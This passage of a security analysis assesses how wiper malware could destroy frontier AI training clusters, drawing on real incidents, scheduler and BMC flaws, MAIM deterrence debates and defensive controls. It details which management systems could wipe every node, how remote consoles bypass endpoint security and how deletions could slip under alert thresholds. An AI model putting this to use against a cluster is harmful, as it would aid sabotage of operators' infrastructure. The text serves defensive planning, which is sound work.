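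That figure matches the attackers' claim. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that Stryker's chief executive cited 40,000 laptops. Phones may explain part of the difference, but the lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the company.

Later that month, a criminal group called TeamPCP released malware written to destroy Kubernetes clusters. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the malware checked whether a computer had Iranian time or language settings. If so, it would erase data on every node of a Kubernetes cluster if it had access to one, and otherwise wipe only that computer.

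Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told KrebsOnSecurity there was no reliable way to tell whether the malware had destroyed anything. The malware was active only briefly, and he thought the group might just have wanted attention. The case is good evidence that criminals have thought of wiping whole clusters, but not that anyone has succeeded in doing so.

In most of these attacks, as in 2013, the intruders used a channel that administrators or vendors had set up for legitimate work. The channel has varied over the years, from a contractor's laptop to a cloud service, but attackers still use this approach.

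### Systems that can change every node

In 2013, each victim's patch management server could install software on thousands of PCs. In a training cluster, several systems share that power.

| System | Normal purpose | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Image server | Installs the operating system on the nodes | Give nodes a damaged system the next time they install it or start from the network |
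| Job scheduler | Starts programs on the nodes | Run a destructive program on all of them, given root rights |
| Container orchestration | Keeps software running across many machines | Start a destructive program on every node |
| BMCs | Control power, start-up and firmware | Switch nodes off, start them from another system or damage their firmware |

Kubernetes, for example, has a standard feature that runs one copy of a program on every node. Administrators use it for monitoring software, which has to run on every machine. An intruder with the same rights could use it to run a wiper across the whole cluster.

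#### Weaknesses in schedulers

The scheduler Slurm must verify who sent each request. Most Slurm clusters use a program called MUNGE for this, which attaches an encrypted statement of the sender's identity. Every machine in the cluster holds the same secret key for making and checking these statements, so anyone who obtains the key can pose as any user, including root.

In February 2026, MUNGE's developers announced a flaw that could expose this key. Cybersecurity Help's *Privilege escalation in MUNGE* (2026) explains that a person with an ordinary account on the machine could make MUNGE leak the key from memory. The bulletin rates the severity as low, but SchedMD, which develops Slurm, told operators to treat the flaw as if it gave ordinary users root rights. SchedMD's assessment is more relevant to a training cluster because the company considered what a stolen key would allow in Slurm.

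A patch was available, and clusters that used Slurm's own authentication system were not affected. But SchedMD advised against switching to that system as a quick fix, because operators cannot safely switch while jobs are running. They would have to interrupt a training run to do it.

More Slurm flaws became public later in 2026. SchedMD's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available (CVE-2026-65107 et seq)* describes one that let operators, who have fewer rights than administrators, alter administrators' accounts. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes another, a memory error in a Slurm process that can run as root. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the error in its newer releases but still listed an older release as vulnerable.

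#### Weaknesses in BMCs and other management systems

There is evidence of actual attacks on BMCs. A flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software from the company AMI, let attackers bypass the login. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. Eclypsium, the security company that found it, thought it might be the first BMC flaw on the list.

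Eclypsium also calls ordinary security software "useless" once an attacker controls a BMC. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has reason to use strong language, but most ordinary security software does not monitor BMCs.

More than a dozen server makers use MegaRAC. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* lists the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server for AI work, among the models with the flaw. It warns that an attacker could permanently disable motherboards or make servers restart endlessly. The attacker would first have to reach the BMCs, which a careful operator keeps on a separate network. The government's listing confirms that someone had exploited the flaw but does not identify the victims.

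Two other NVIDIA products have had flaws of this kind. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-0138* (2024) describes a missing login check in part of Base Command Manager, which installs and manages software across a cluster. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) describes a flaw in UFM Enterprise, which manages the high-speed network between nodes, that could let a user with limited rights run code and gain more control. An attacker who only switched this network off would stop a training run without destroying anything, so Base Command Manager is the closer match to a patch server.

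None of this shows that a frontier developer was vulnerable. Operators may have installed the patches in time, and some large developers use their own software. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 3 with an in-house scheduler.

The argument also does not depend on the flaws. The Stryker attackers used Intune's wipe function for its intended purpose, on devices that accepted the command as legitimate. A cluster's management systems would have the power to change every node even if their software had no flaws, because nobody could run thousands of servers by hand.

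A training cluster may be easier to damage uniformly than the networks attacked in 2013. The DarkSeoul script needed separate routines for four kinds of Unix, but a cluster may consist of thousands of nearly identical servers with the same firmware, so a single flaw or command could affect them all.

### From office computers to the cluster

The DarkSeoul malware used root passwords that administrators had saved on their PCs to reach Unix servers. The attackers at the Polish heating plant also found saved logins. The plant's firewall handled remote logins, and some of its accounts required only a password. The firewall stored shortcuts to a computer that administrators used to reach other systems. Some of these shortcuts included the login, so the attackers could get into that computer without knowing a second password.

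They later copied the plant's Windows account database from a domain controller. In the months before the attack, they moved around the network mainly through Remote Desktop, as the plant's staff did, so their connections attracted little suspicion.

The wind and solar farms provide rough evidence of how much a non-default password helps. Some control computers still had the default administrator password from their installation, and the attackers logged in to them and ran their wiper. On computers with a different password, CERT Polska found failed attempts to break it, and those computers survived. The attackers and their goal were the same in both cases, though this was not a controlled experiment.

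An intruder might also reach a cluster through the tools that developers use to build software. On 19 March 2026, TeamPCP added malicious code to official releases of Trivy, a program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to the security company Wiz, the altered versions stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens. A developer who ran a routine security check could have given the attackers the credentials to enter a cluster.

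AI developers have faced this problem before. Guo and Tomlinson mention that in December 2022 attackers slipped a malicious package into the software supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models.

Researchers at an AI company need to start jobs, read logs and load checkpoints, so their computers need some path to the cluster. A researcher's login should not be enough to erase the nodes, but it might allow an attacker to delete the checkpoints that the researcher can write to, or to exploit a flaw like the one in MUNGE, which required only an ordinary account.

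Developers can do a lot to stop attackers from using stored credentials. If administrators have to use a physical security key and their logins expire after an hour, a saved password is of little use to an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson recommend checking every user, device and request continuously, even inside the network. Frontier developers may already do this. Stored credentials are clearly a common weakness, but a careful developer has a better chance of making this premise untrue than any of the others.

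### How simple the malware can be

The wiper from the Polish heating plant, which CERT Polska named DynoWiper, was hardly more advanced than the DarkSeoul wipers. It had no code for hiding from antivirus software and would not start again after a reboot. Its list of folders to skip contained a typing error.

DynoWiper overwrote 16 bytes at up to 4,096 places in each file, a maximum of 65,536 bytes regardless of the file's size, and then deleted the files. This could quickly ruin documents on a PC, but a checkpoint file of many gigabytes would still contain nearly all its numbers after the overwriting. The main harm would come from the deletion, which specialists can sometimes reverse.

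The manufacturing company was attacked with a different wiper, LazyWiper. CERT Polska believes that a language model probably wrote its central function. The function skipped about a third of each file, apparently to save time, but was so inefficient that overwriting the whole file would have been faster, so the wiper's developer evidently either didn't need much skill or didn't use it.

The Stryker attackers needed even less destructive code because Intune already had a wipe function. Stryker at first said it had found no malware. Investigators later found a malicious file that helped the attackers hide their activity, but it could not spread to other machines.

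All this supports the view that access is harder to get than a wiper. But access and simple malware are not always enough, as the heating plant shows. Antivirus software failed to recognise DynoWiper, but the plant also had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches what programs do. The EDR software had placed decoy files on the computers, and it stopped DynoWiper when the wiper began to change them.

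The attackers used another method on servers. Through a remote console, they started a server from a small Linux system they had downloaded, then overwrote parts of its disks with random data. Any security software installed in the server's normal operating system could not stop this, because that system was not running. CERT Polska found traces of permanent destruction on the disks of one server.

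This is the most useful detail of the Polish case for defenders of training clusters, because BMCs commonly provide the same kind of remote console. Security software on the nodes might stop a program like DynoWiper, but an intruder who controlled the BMCs could restart the nodes without that software. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that the size and speed of AI data centres make it hard to detect unusual activity as it happens.

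### Recovery in the later attacks

Kyivstar recovered in about eight days. Maersk took about ten days to reinstall some 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Stryker was still restoring production lines two weeks after it was attacked, and MedTech Dive reported that all its manufacturing, ordering and shipping systems were running again after about a month. The 10 days assumed earlier for rebuilding a cluster is at the low end of this range.

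Much of the delay comes from being unable to trust the systems that survive. Stryker rebuilt machines from scratch or restored them from backups made before the known period of the intrusion. If intruders have been inside for nine months, as in South Korea, a company that does the same may have to use backups more than nine months old.

Attackers can also deliberately make repairs harder. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers reset firewalls to their factory settings, which erased most of the record of their actions. They gave other devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses, so technicians could not simply log in and restore the settings.

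A training cluster could recover faster than these companies did. Its servers are in one or a few places, while Stryker's laptops were spread across many countries. Its operator could also reinstall nodes automatically if the attack left the installation system and the firmware intact. Recovery would probably still be slow after a more thorough attack that damaged those too.

### Where the comparison is weakest

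#### Windows PCs and Linux servers

Most of the machines that attackers wiped in these cases ran Windows. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) states that the attack was confined to the company's Microsoft systems. Its hospital communication products that ran on Linux or on Amazon's or Google's cloud kept working. DynoWiper looked for Windows drives and could not have run on a Linux node.

Linux still does little to stop an attacker who prepares for it. The DarkSeoul attackers wrote a script for Unix servers. At some Polish wind and solar farms, attackers logged in to Linux-based controllers with a default root password and deleted all the files. The Stryker case mainly shows the value of separation, because the attackers might also have been able to erase its Linux systems if the same administrators' accounts had controlled them.

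#### Defences in 2013 and today

Security has improved since 2013. The best evidence is the outcome at the Polish heating plant, because a South Korean bank hit by the same method in 2013 lost its computers. After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval before a management system can wipe devices. Few of the companies hit in 2013 probably had a similar safeguard on their patch servers.

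But Stryker was a large company with modern software, and it still lost tens of thousands of laptops. A frontier AI developer probably has better security than Stryker or a heating plant, but it may also face more capable attackers, so it is not necessarily safer.

#### Six victims or one

The DarkSeoul attackers targeted six companies and did not need to succeed against every one. Woori Bank reportedly fended them off, but the attack made headlines around the world. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance of success against each target, the chance of at least one success would be 98% with six targets, compared with 50% with one.

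South Korean companies also used management software from the same few vendors, so the attackers could reuse much of their work. A frontier cluster may have an unusual mix of commercial and in-house software that an attacker would have to study specifically. But the attacker could devote all of that effort to a single target, as the intruders at Kyivstar apparently did for months.

Some developers train a model across several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. An attack on one site might leave the others intact, unless the same accounts control them all.

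#### The missing case

None of the attacks described here is known to have destroyed a cluster that was training a frontier model. The accusations against the ByteDance intern concern a training cluster, but nobody accuses him of erasing it. The TeamPCP malware targeted Kubernetes clusters in general and may not have wiped any. The evidence about frontier clusters therefore comes from their design and from attacks on other kinds of systems.

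### Feasibility, pattern and likelihood

The 2013 attack proved that intruders could use a company's own management system to erase thousands of computers within minutes. Networks differ, so applying this to a training cluster requires an inference. The inference is reasonable because clusters have management systems that are at least as powerful, and because attackers have already used remote consoles and root logins to destroy Linux machines and servers.

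From Nonghyup in 2011 to Stryker in 2026, attackers have repeatedly used trusted access to harm the organizations it belonged to, in several countries and industries. A developer can use this pattern to decide which systems to examine first, even without knowing who might attack.

The 2013 attack and the pattern don't show how likely an attack on a cluster is. Estimating that would require knowing how many attackers tried and failed, and how many similar targets they left alone. Successful attacks get more attention than failures, and even serious incidents can stay hidden for months. The public learned of the attack on the second Polish heating plant only about eight months after it happened.

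Years without an attack on a frontier cluster would not settle the question either, because there are so few of these clusters. Suppose that 20 of them had each operated for three years and nobody had wiped any. This would give 60 cluster-years of experience. If each cluster had the same independent risk every year, the chance of such a clean record would be:

chance of no attack = (1 − yearly risk)<sup>60</sup>

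| Assumed yearly risk per cluster | Chance of no attack in 60 cluster-years | Expected attacks across 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | One a year |
| 1% | 55% | One every 5 years |
| 0.1% | 94% | One every 50 years |

The clean record would be good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but would do little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. That difference affects how much to spend on protection. In the earlier example, a wiping attack cost $81.6 million in lost computing time, so the expected yearly loss for each cluster is $816,000 at a 1% risk and $81,600 at 0.1%.

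## Whether an attacker would choose destruction over theft

The risk of a wiping attack depends partly on what an attacker would gain from it. An intruder with administrator rights over a training cluster may be able to steal the model as well as erase it, and a stolen model has obvious uses. But some states might care more about stopping a rival than about catching up with it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

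*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival might use such a system to develop weapons that could overcome even nuclear deterrence, or it might lose control of the system and endanger every country. Since either outcome would threaten their survival, other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

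Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. A state that expects its rivals to wreck a dangerous AI project has less reason to start one. They argue that great powers are already in this situation because large data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. They also recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, so that the threat of sabotage remains credible.

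It sets out an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest action to the most severe:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making GPUs fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
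| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

A wiping attack like the 2013 one would count as overt sabotage, because the owner would notice it almost at once. Theft of weights is also listed as sabotage, even though the owner's model still works, because it narrows the gap between two countries, just as damage to the leader's project does. A state that followed this escalation ladder would steal the model or quietly interfere with its training before it wiped anything.

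Quiet interference is also attractive because the results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so developers may mistake sabotage for bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that attackers could corrupt weights and gradients, or disrupt the software that handles faulty GPUs. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, malware designed to secretly damage Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The accusations against the ByteDance intern make this plausible, since his colleagues say they took months to find out why their training kept failing.

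The theory is therefore a better argument for sabotage in general than for wipers. A state would have a reason to use a wiper if subtle interference had failed, if it had too little time for slower methods, or if it wanted its rival to notice the attack and take it as a warning.

### Objections and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would behave this way. They point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a rival may never see a clear moment at which an attack becomes justified. The rival may also be unable to tell how advanced a project is, particularly if the developer hides it or spreads it over many sites.

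*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the US power grid to test where the line is. This is only weak evidence, because rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid in peacetime anyway.

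Hendrycks and Khoja also propose a more specific red line, the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. The 17-day delay from the wiping attack in the earlier example could be decisive in a race lasting weeks, if the attacker already had access, but would change little in a race lasting years.

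Wildeford and Delaney also object that victims may not be able to tell who attacked them. That would be a serious problem for a system like MAD, which depends on retaliation. On this point, Hendrycks and Khoja reply convincingly that MAIM works by pre-emption, so a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Difficult attribution even makes sabotage more attractive, because an attacker who can plausibly deny responsibility has less to fear.

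Escalation is a harder objection to answer. In a 2018 review of nuclear policy, the US government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a government that orders an attack.

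Finally, an attack may not work. Wildeford and Delaney note that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even the threat of sabotage would slow a rival by forcing it to spend money on protection. But a state considering an actual attack would want to know how much time it could gain.

### How much delay destruction would cause

A quantitative model of physical strikes on AI hardware estimates that they would delay the training of a superintelligent system by roughly one to five years. The model starts with the amount of computing needed to train such a system, projects American and Chinese computing power and improvements in software, removes some of the hardware, and calculates how much later each country would reach the target.

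The strikes vary in the share of hardware they destroy, whether they also hit chip factories, and whether they happen once or continue. The model also varies whether the victim's government gives the surviving chips to its leading AI company. It assumes the victim keeps building data centres at the planned pace, although investors might be reluctant to pay for buildings that an enemy could bomb. It also assumes China has about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the time of the strikes.

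Bombing only the data centres would cause little delay, even if it destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips, because so many new chips are on the way. As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, the total doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 units without affecting later deliveries. The 100 units delivered over the next year would bring the total to 110, more than the country had before the attack.

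| Time after the attack | Without the attack | With the attack | How far behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

These invented figures leave out the work the lost chips would have done in the meantime, but they show how quickly growth can make up for a single attack.

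Destroying the chip factories causes a much longer delay, at best almost ten times as long in the model. But the attacker would have to do it early, before most of the necessary chips were in place and probably before there was good evidence that the rival's AI was dangerous. Attacking factories and data centres together extends the period in which strikes are useful. The greatest delay comes from destroying 90% of new computing power every month, which would amount to a long war.

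The victim could also recover much of the loss by reallocating its surviving computing power. If its government gave 90% of it to the leading company, this would almost cancel out a combined attack on factories and data centres. After a lighter attack, the company could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. In every scenario, strikes in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of three years or less.

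The model covers only physical strikes, so its results should not be applied to wipers. A wiper usually leaves the chips intact, so the owner can resume training after rebuilding the software and restoring the data. If each wiping attack delayed training by 17 days, a one-year delay would require more than 20 attacks, and the owner would be on guard after the first. Malware that permanently damaged firmware would come closer to a physical strike. A wiper could also destroy weights and training data, which the model leaves out. If no copies survived, the delay would depend on how long the lost work had taken.

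The results support Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about lasting deterrence, but they do not rule out an attack by a state that wants only a short delay, for example during a military crisis.

### Strikes on data centres in 2026

Iran has shown that a state may be willing to destroy data centres in wartime. On 1 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. Another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). AWS confirmed the damage and Iran confirmed targeting Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

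AWS immediately warned that repairs would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In September it announced that some data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that this included everything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three AWS zones in the UAE. AWS separates its zones so that a local fault in one does not affect the others, but the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones, which was more than this design could withstand. Spare machines in a training cluster would likewise fail to protect it if an attack damaged them along with the machines they are meant to replace.

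Most customers in the UAE were able to resume work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). What happened in Bahrain is less clear. The whole AWS region there went offline in April. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main facility in the country with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, but this remains only the Guards' claim.

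In October 2026, Ukrainian drones put three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex out of action, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The sites housed three supercomputers with American AI chips that Russia cannot easily replace. A few days later, drones reportedly hit a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

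It is uncertain whether Ukraine chose these targets because of AI. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's plans to develop AI. The Council on Foreign Relations presents the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* (Heins, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point: "You didn’t think it would stop with just Yandex, did you?" The remark suggests that Ukraine was deliberately attacking data centres, but does not explain why.

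None of these strikes hit a frontier AI developer. One Russian university estimates that Russia trails the leaders by three to five years, and the AWS sites provided general cloud services. Iran threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the UAE, part of the Stargate project, but had not carried out the threat. Iran and Ukraine were also each already at war, so they had little reason to hide and less to lose from escalation. The strikes are good evidence of what states will do in a war, but weak evidence that they would sabotage a rival in peacetime.

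Malware would suit a peacetime attacker better than drones. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a study by the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories of how countries could weaken each other's AI capabilities. According to the article, cyberattacks leave less evidence of who was responsible than physical strikes do. They can also reach places that drones cannot. For example, the study covers a site in Indiana with the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. Few countries could bomb it, even though its location is public.

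### What different attackers would gain

For most attackers, theft is a better use of access than destruction. A thief gains a model and, if nobody notices the copying, can stay in the network to take the next one. An attacker who runs a wiper reveals the intrusion, so the owner will look for the way in and close it, and the attacker gains only the harm done to the owner.

#### A rival that is behind

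Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would help it stay competitive. Suppose a rival is six months behind. A wiping attack that sets the leader back 17 days would close about 9% of the gap. Stealing the leader's newest model would close most of the gap at once, at least in what the rival's best model can do.

Theft also has limits, because the rival needs enough chips to run the stolen model and does not acquire all the knowledge that went into making it. The leader will pull ahead again as it trains better models. But a thief who remains undetected can steal those models too, while an attacker who has just wiped the cluster must first break in again.

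Destruction makes more sense for a rival that is level with its competitor or slightly ahead. Such a rival has less to learn from the competitor's model, so it may value even a short delay more. A government that thinks the model is too dangerous to exist might also prefer destruction, because stealing the model would create another copy.

#### A state under sanctions

A state that cannot buy advanced chips has a particularly strong reason to steal model weights, because it could not train a similar model itself and running one takes far fewer chips. But a state already cut off from much of the world economy has less to lose if the victims of a destructive attack respond with more sanctions.

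The 2013 attack suggests that a state attacker does not always choose theft. If the attribution to North Korea is right, its hackers had access to several banks for months and used it to erase computers, with no known theft. They probably wanted to intimidate South Korea or cause visible disruption, which secret theft would not have done.

Hendrycks and Khoja mention the extreme possibility that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, a developer that became very good at stopping theft could make destruction more likely. This is speculation, and developers should still protect their weights, but they should not assume that an attacker who fails to steal a model will give up.

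#### Criminals

Most criminals want money. They could sell stolen weights, threaten to publish them, or encrypt a cluster and demand a ransom. An owner facing a loss of $81.6 million, as in the earlier example, might pay millions for a working decryption key. Permanently wiping the cluster would earn the criminals nothing unless somebody had hired them to do it.

Even so, a criminal attack could end in destruction if the attackers lost the decryption key or their software damaged the checkpoints while encrypting them. TeamPCP's malware for erasing Kubernetes clusters suggests that some criminals will release a wiper without any obvious way to profit from it.

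#### Activists

People who want to stop AI development have little use for a stolen model, and publishing it would help spread the technology they oppose. A wiper would suit their aim much better, particularly because it would attract attention. Most activists would never consider such an attack, and the few who might would probably have more trouble than a state getting into a frontier cluster.

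The greater danger may be a state that pretends to be an activist group. Two hacktivist groups claimed responsibility for the 2013 attack, and both were probably invented. That disguise would be more convincing in an attack on an AI company today, because many people oppose AI and the building of data centres. The victim should therefore be careful about accepting such a claim.

#### Insiders

An employee may already have the access that an outsider needs months to get. Some employees might steal a model for money, or because a foreign government has bribed or blackmailed them. Others might destroy it because they are angry with a colleague or the company, or because they believe the model is too dangerous to finish.

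Wiping the cluster is risky for an insider who wants to keep their job and avoid prosecution, because few people have the rights needed to do it. Small disruptions are easier to hide. This fits the ByteDance case, in which nobody accuses the intern of erasing anything. An employee who has just resigned or expects to be dismissed has less to lose, and their choice may depend on how quickly the company withdraws their access.

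### Stealing first and wiping afterwards

An attacker could steal the weights and then erase the cluster. A rival that did both could catch up with the leader and also delay it. If the wiper destroyed the logs too, the owner could spend weeks on repairs without realising that a competitor had the model.

An attacker who wants to both steal and destroy files must copy them before erasing them. The attacker also has to weigh how long wiping the cluster would delay its owner against the value of staying hidden. Suppose a thief can take a new model every four months. Wiping the cluster today might delay the owner by 17 days, but the thief would lose access to all later models, so a patient thief would probably leave the cluster alone.

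An attacker who can steal models from a training cluster has more reason to wipe it when that access is about to end or has become less valuable. The owner may have found part of the intrusion, or may be about to replace the system through which the intruder got in. War may have broken out, making immediate damage worth more than future models. The attacker may also have taken a model so capable that later ones no longer matter. In each case, the attacker gives up little by wiping the cluster and could still harm the owner.

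If a company finds a thief in its network and cuts off only some of the thief's accounts, the thief will know they have been discovered and may use the remaining accounts to destroy whatever they can reach.

### How much skill an attacker needs

The cybersecurity researcher Timothy Junio thought the most important lesson of the attacks on South Korea was that weak attackers can do great damage. *More Shots Fired on the Cyber Front*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, reports his view that such attackers do not need the skill that went into Stuxnet. The group behind Operation Troy was willing to wait for users to make mistakes, and poor law enforcement allowed it to stay hidden for years.

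Junio's point applies to training clusters, although getting administrator rights at a frontier developer may be much harder than it was at a South Korean broadcaster. Patience helps an attacker get them, because a large company will probably make a mistake sooner or later.

An attacker who can break in but can't stay hidden for weeks may be able to destroy a model without being able to steal it. In the earlier example of a model with one trillion weights, the weights alone fill about 2 terabytes. A thief who copied them at 1 megabyte per second to avoid attention would need about 23 days, and someone could notice the transfer at any time, while a wiper that is already in place needs only minutes.

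AI models can already help write wipers, as one probably did with LazyWiper in Poland. But people could write wipers without AI, so this help adds little to an attacker's abilities.

AI could help more with the harder tasks of finding flaws and learning how an unfamiliar network works. A capable model could read a cluster's in-house code and configuration files much faster than people could. This would help both thieves and saboteurs, but thieves would still have to get terabytes of data out unnoticed.

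Wildeford and Delaney note that AI could improve both cyberattack and cyberdefence. Frontier developers can use their newest models to look for flaws before anyone else has access to those models. That advantage would be greatest against criminals and activists, who mostly depend on publicly available models, and smallest against a state that had already stolen the developer's model.

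## Which defences work against theft, destruction or both

A developer that finds an intruder in its network usually can't tell whether the intruder wants to copy the model or erase it. Thieves and saboteurs need much of the same access, so controls that restrict it help against both. Their methods differ at the last step, when a thief has to move terabytes out of the network and a saboteur has to overwrite or delete them. Controls that act at that step help against only one of these harms, and some make the other more likely.

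| Effect | Controls |
|---|---|
| Help against both | Strong authentication, no stored root logins, separated networks, a guarded management plane, monitoring |
| Help only against theft | Limits on outgoing data, few copies of the weights, confidential computing |
| Help only against destruction | Offline and unalterable copies, delayed deletion, two-person approval to delete, staged updates, separate backup administrators, firmware recovery, rehearsed rebuilding |
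| Help against one and hinder defence against the other | Extra copies, keys that nobody can replace, outgoing limits that also block backups |

### Controls that help against both

#### Logins

Many companies protect logins with a password and a code from a text message or an app. A fake login page can collect both and pass them to the real site. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect model weights from theft, mentions a criminal service that got past such codes for $400 a month. A hardware security key resists this trick because its reply is valid only for the site the browser is connected to. RAND recommends asking for the key again if more than about a minute has passed since the last check, so that an intruder on a researcher's PC cannot reuse that morning's login.

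Hardware keys protect only the logins that require them. Malware can still use an administrator's saved root password to log in to a server that requires only a password. The *Wiper Attack/Response Playbook* (2026) from Belgium's national cybersecurity centre (CCB) recommends software that grants administrator rights only when someone needs them, records the session and changes passwords automatically. A password copied from an administrator's PC would then soon stop working.

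The US Department of Homeland Security's *Best Practices for Continuity of Operations (Handling Destructive Malware)* (2018) adds that an account for logging in to a central management server should not have high privileges on the machines that the server manages. This stops an intruder who steals the login from using it directly on every machine. The server still has those privileges, so it also needs protection.

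#### Networks and the management plane

The Department of Homeland Security advises companies to put the management connections of storage and network devices on parts of the network that accept traffic only from specified places. In a training cluster, the BMCs and installation servers would then accept connections from a few administrators' computers but not from researchers' laptops.

This also helps against theft. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based on input from 21 experts, lists management networks as one route a thief could use to move weights out of a data centre. An operator who watches only the main network could miss such a transfer.

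RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code. For stronger protection, it recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. The delay guards against an attacker who controls two employees' computers and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. RAND meant code that can access the weights, but the same rule could protect installation images and scheduler settings.

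RAND also recommends keeping a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of important software, and frequently comparing it with the software in use. Including the cluster's installation images in the comparison could reveal a wiper hidden in one before the nodes loaded it.

#### Monitoring

Martin considers account monitoring the main control that failed in 2013. He writes that security staff often focus on failed logins, although a successful login with a stolen password can do far more harm. Most also filter patch management activity out of their logs because there is so much of it. He suggests looking for logins that are unusual for that person, such as one during a holiday.

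Monitoring gives staff much less time to stop a wiper than a thief. In the earlier example, a thief copying 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte per second needed about 23 days, so an alarm on day 10 would still save more than half the file. CCB's instructions for first responders allow 15 to 30 minutes to contain a wiper, but the 2013 malware restarted computers after five minutes. Staff have a much better chance of catching a saboteur in the weeks or months before the wiping starts.

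Software can react faster than people, but it needs suitable rules. CCB suggests a critical alert when one process modifies more than 100 files in a minute. That would work well on an office PC, but a checkpoint may consist of only a few dozen very large files, so an attacker could delete a whole checkpoint without triggering the alert. Because training software routinely deletes old checkpoints, a better rule for a cluster might be to raise an alarm whenever anyone deletes the newest one.

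Decoys can catch both thieves and wipers. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to open it, though it notes that many experts think such traps are ineffective. The decoy files at the Polish heating plant did stop a wiper. A decoy has to react to being read to catch a thief and to being changed to catch a wiper.

### Controls that help only against theft

#### Limits on outgoing data

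Researchers often need to run their own code on a model's weights, and that code could copy the weights. One of RAND's solutions is to let approved researchers run any code in a protected environment but limit how much data can leave it, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. For stronger protection, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more.

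RAND warns that a thief might store each weight in 4 bits and still have a model that works well, which would reduce the 2 terabytes in the earlier example to 500 gigabytes. The limit makes stealing even 500 gigabytes impractical, but it has no effect on a wiper.

| | Thief | Wiper |
|---|---|---|
| Data that must cross the boundary | 500 gigabytes going out | 24,576 bytes coming in, the size of each 2013 Windows wiper |
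| Time at 400 kilobytes an hour | About 143 years | Under 4 minutes, if the limit applied to incoming data at all |

A wiper overwrites data where it is stored, so no data has to leave the cluster. An intruder who controls the wiper remotely needs a connection, but the commands are tiny and would easily fit within a bandwidth limit.

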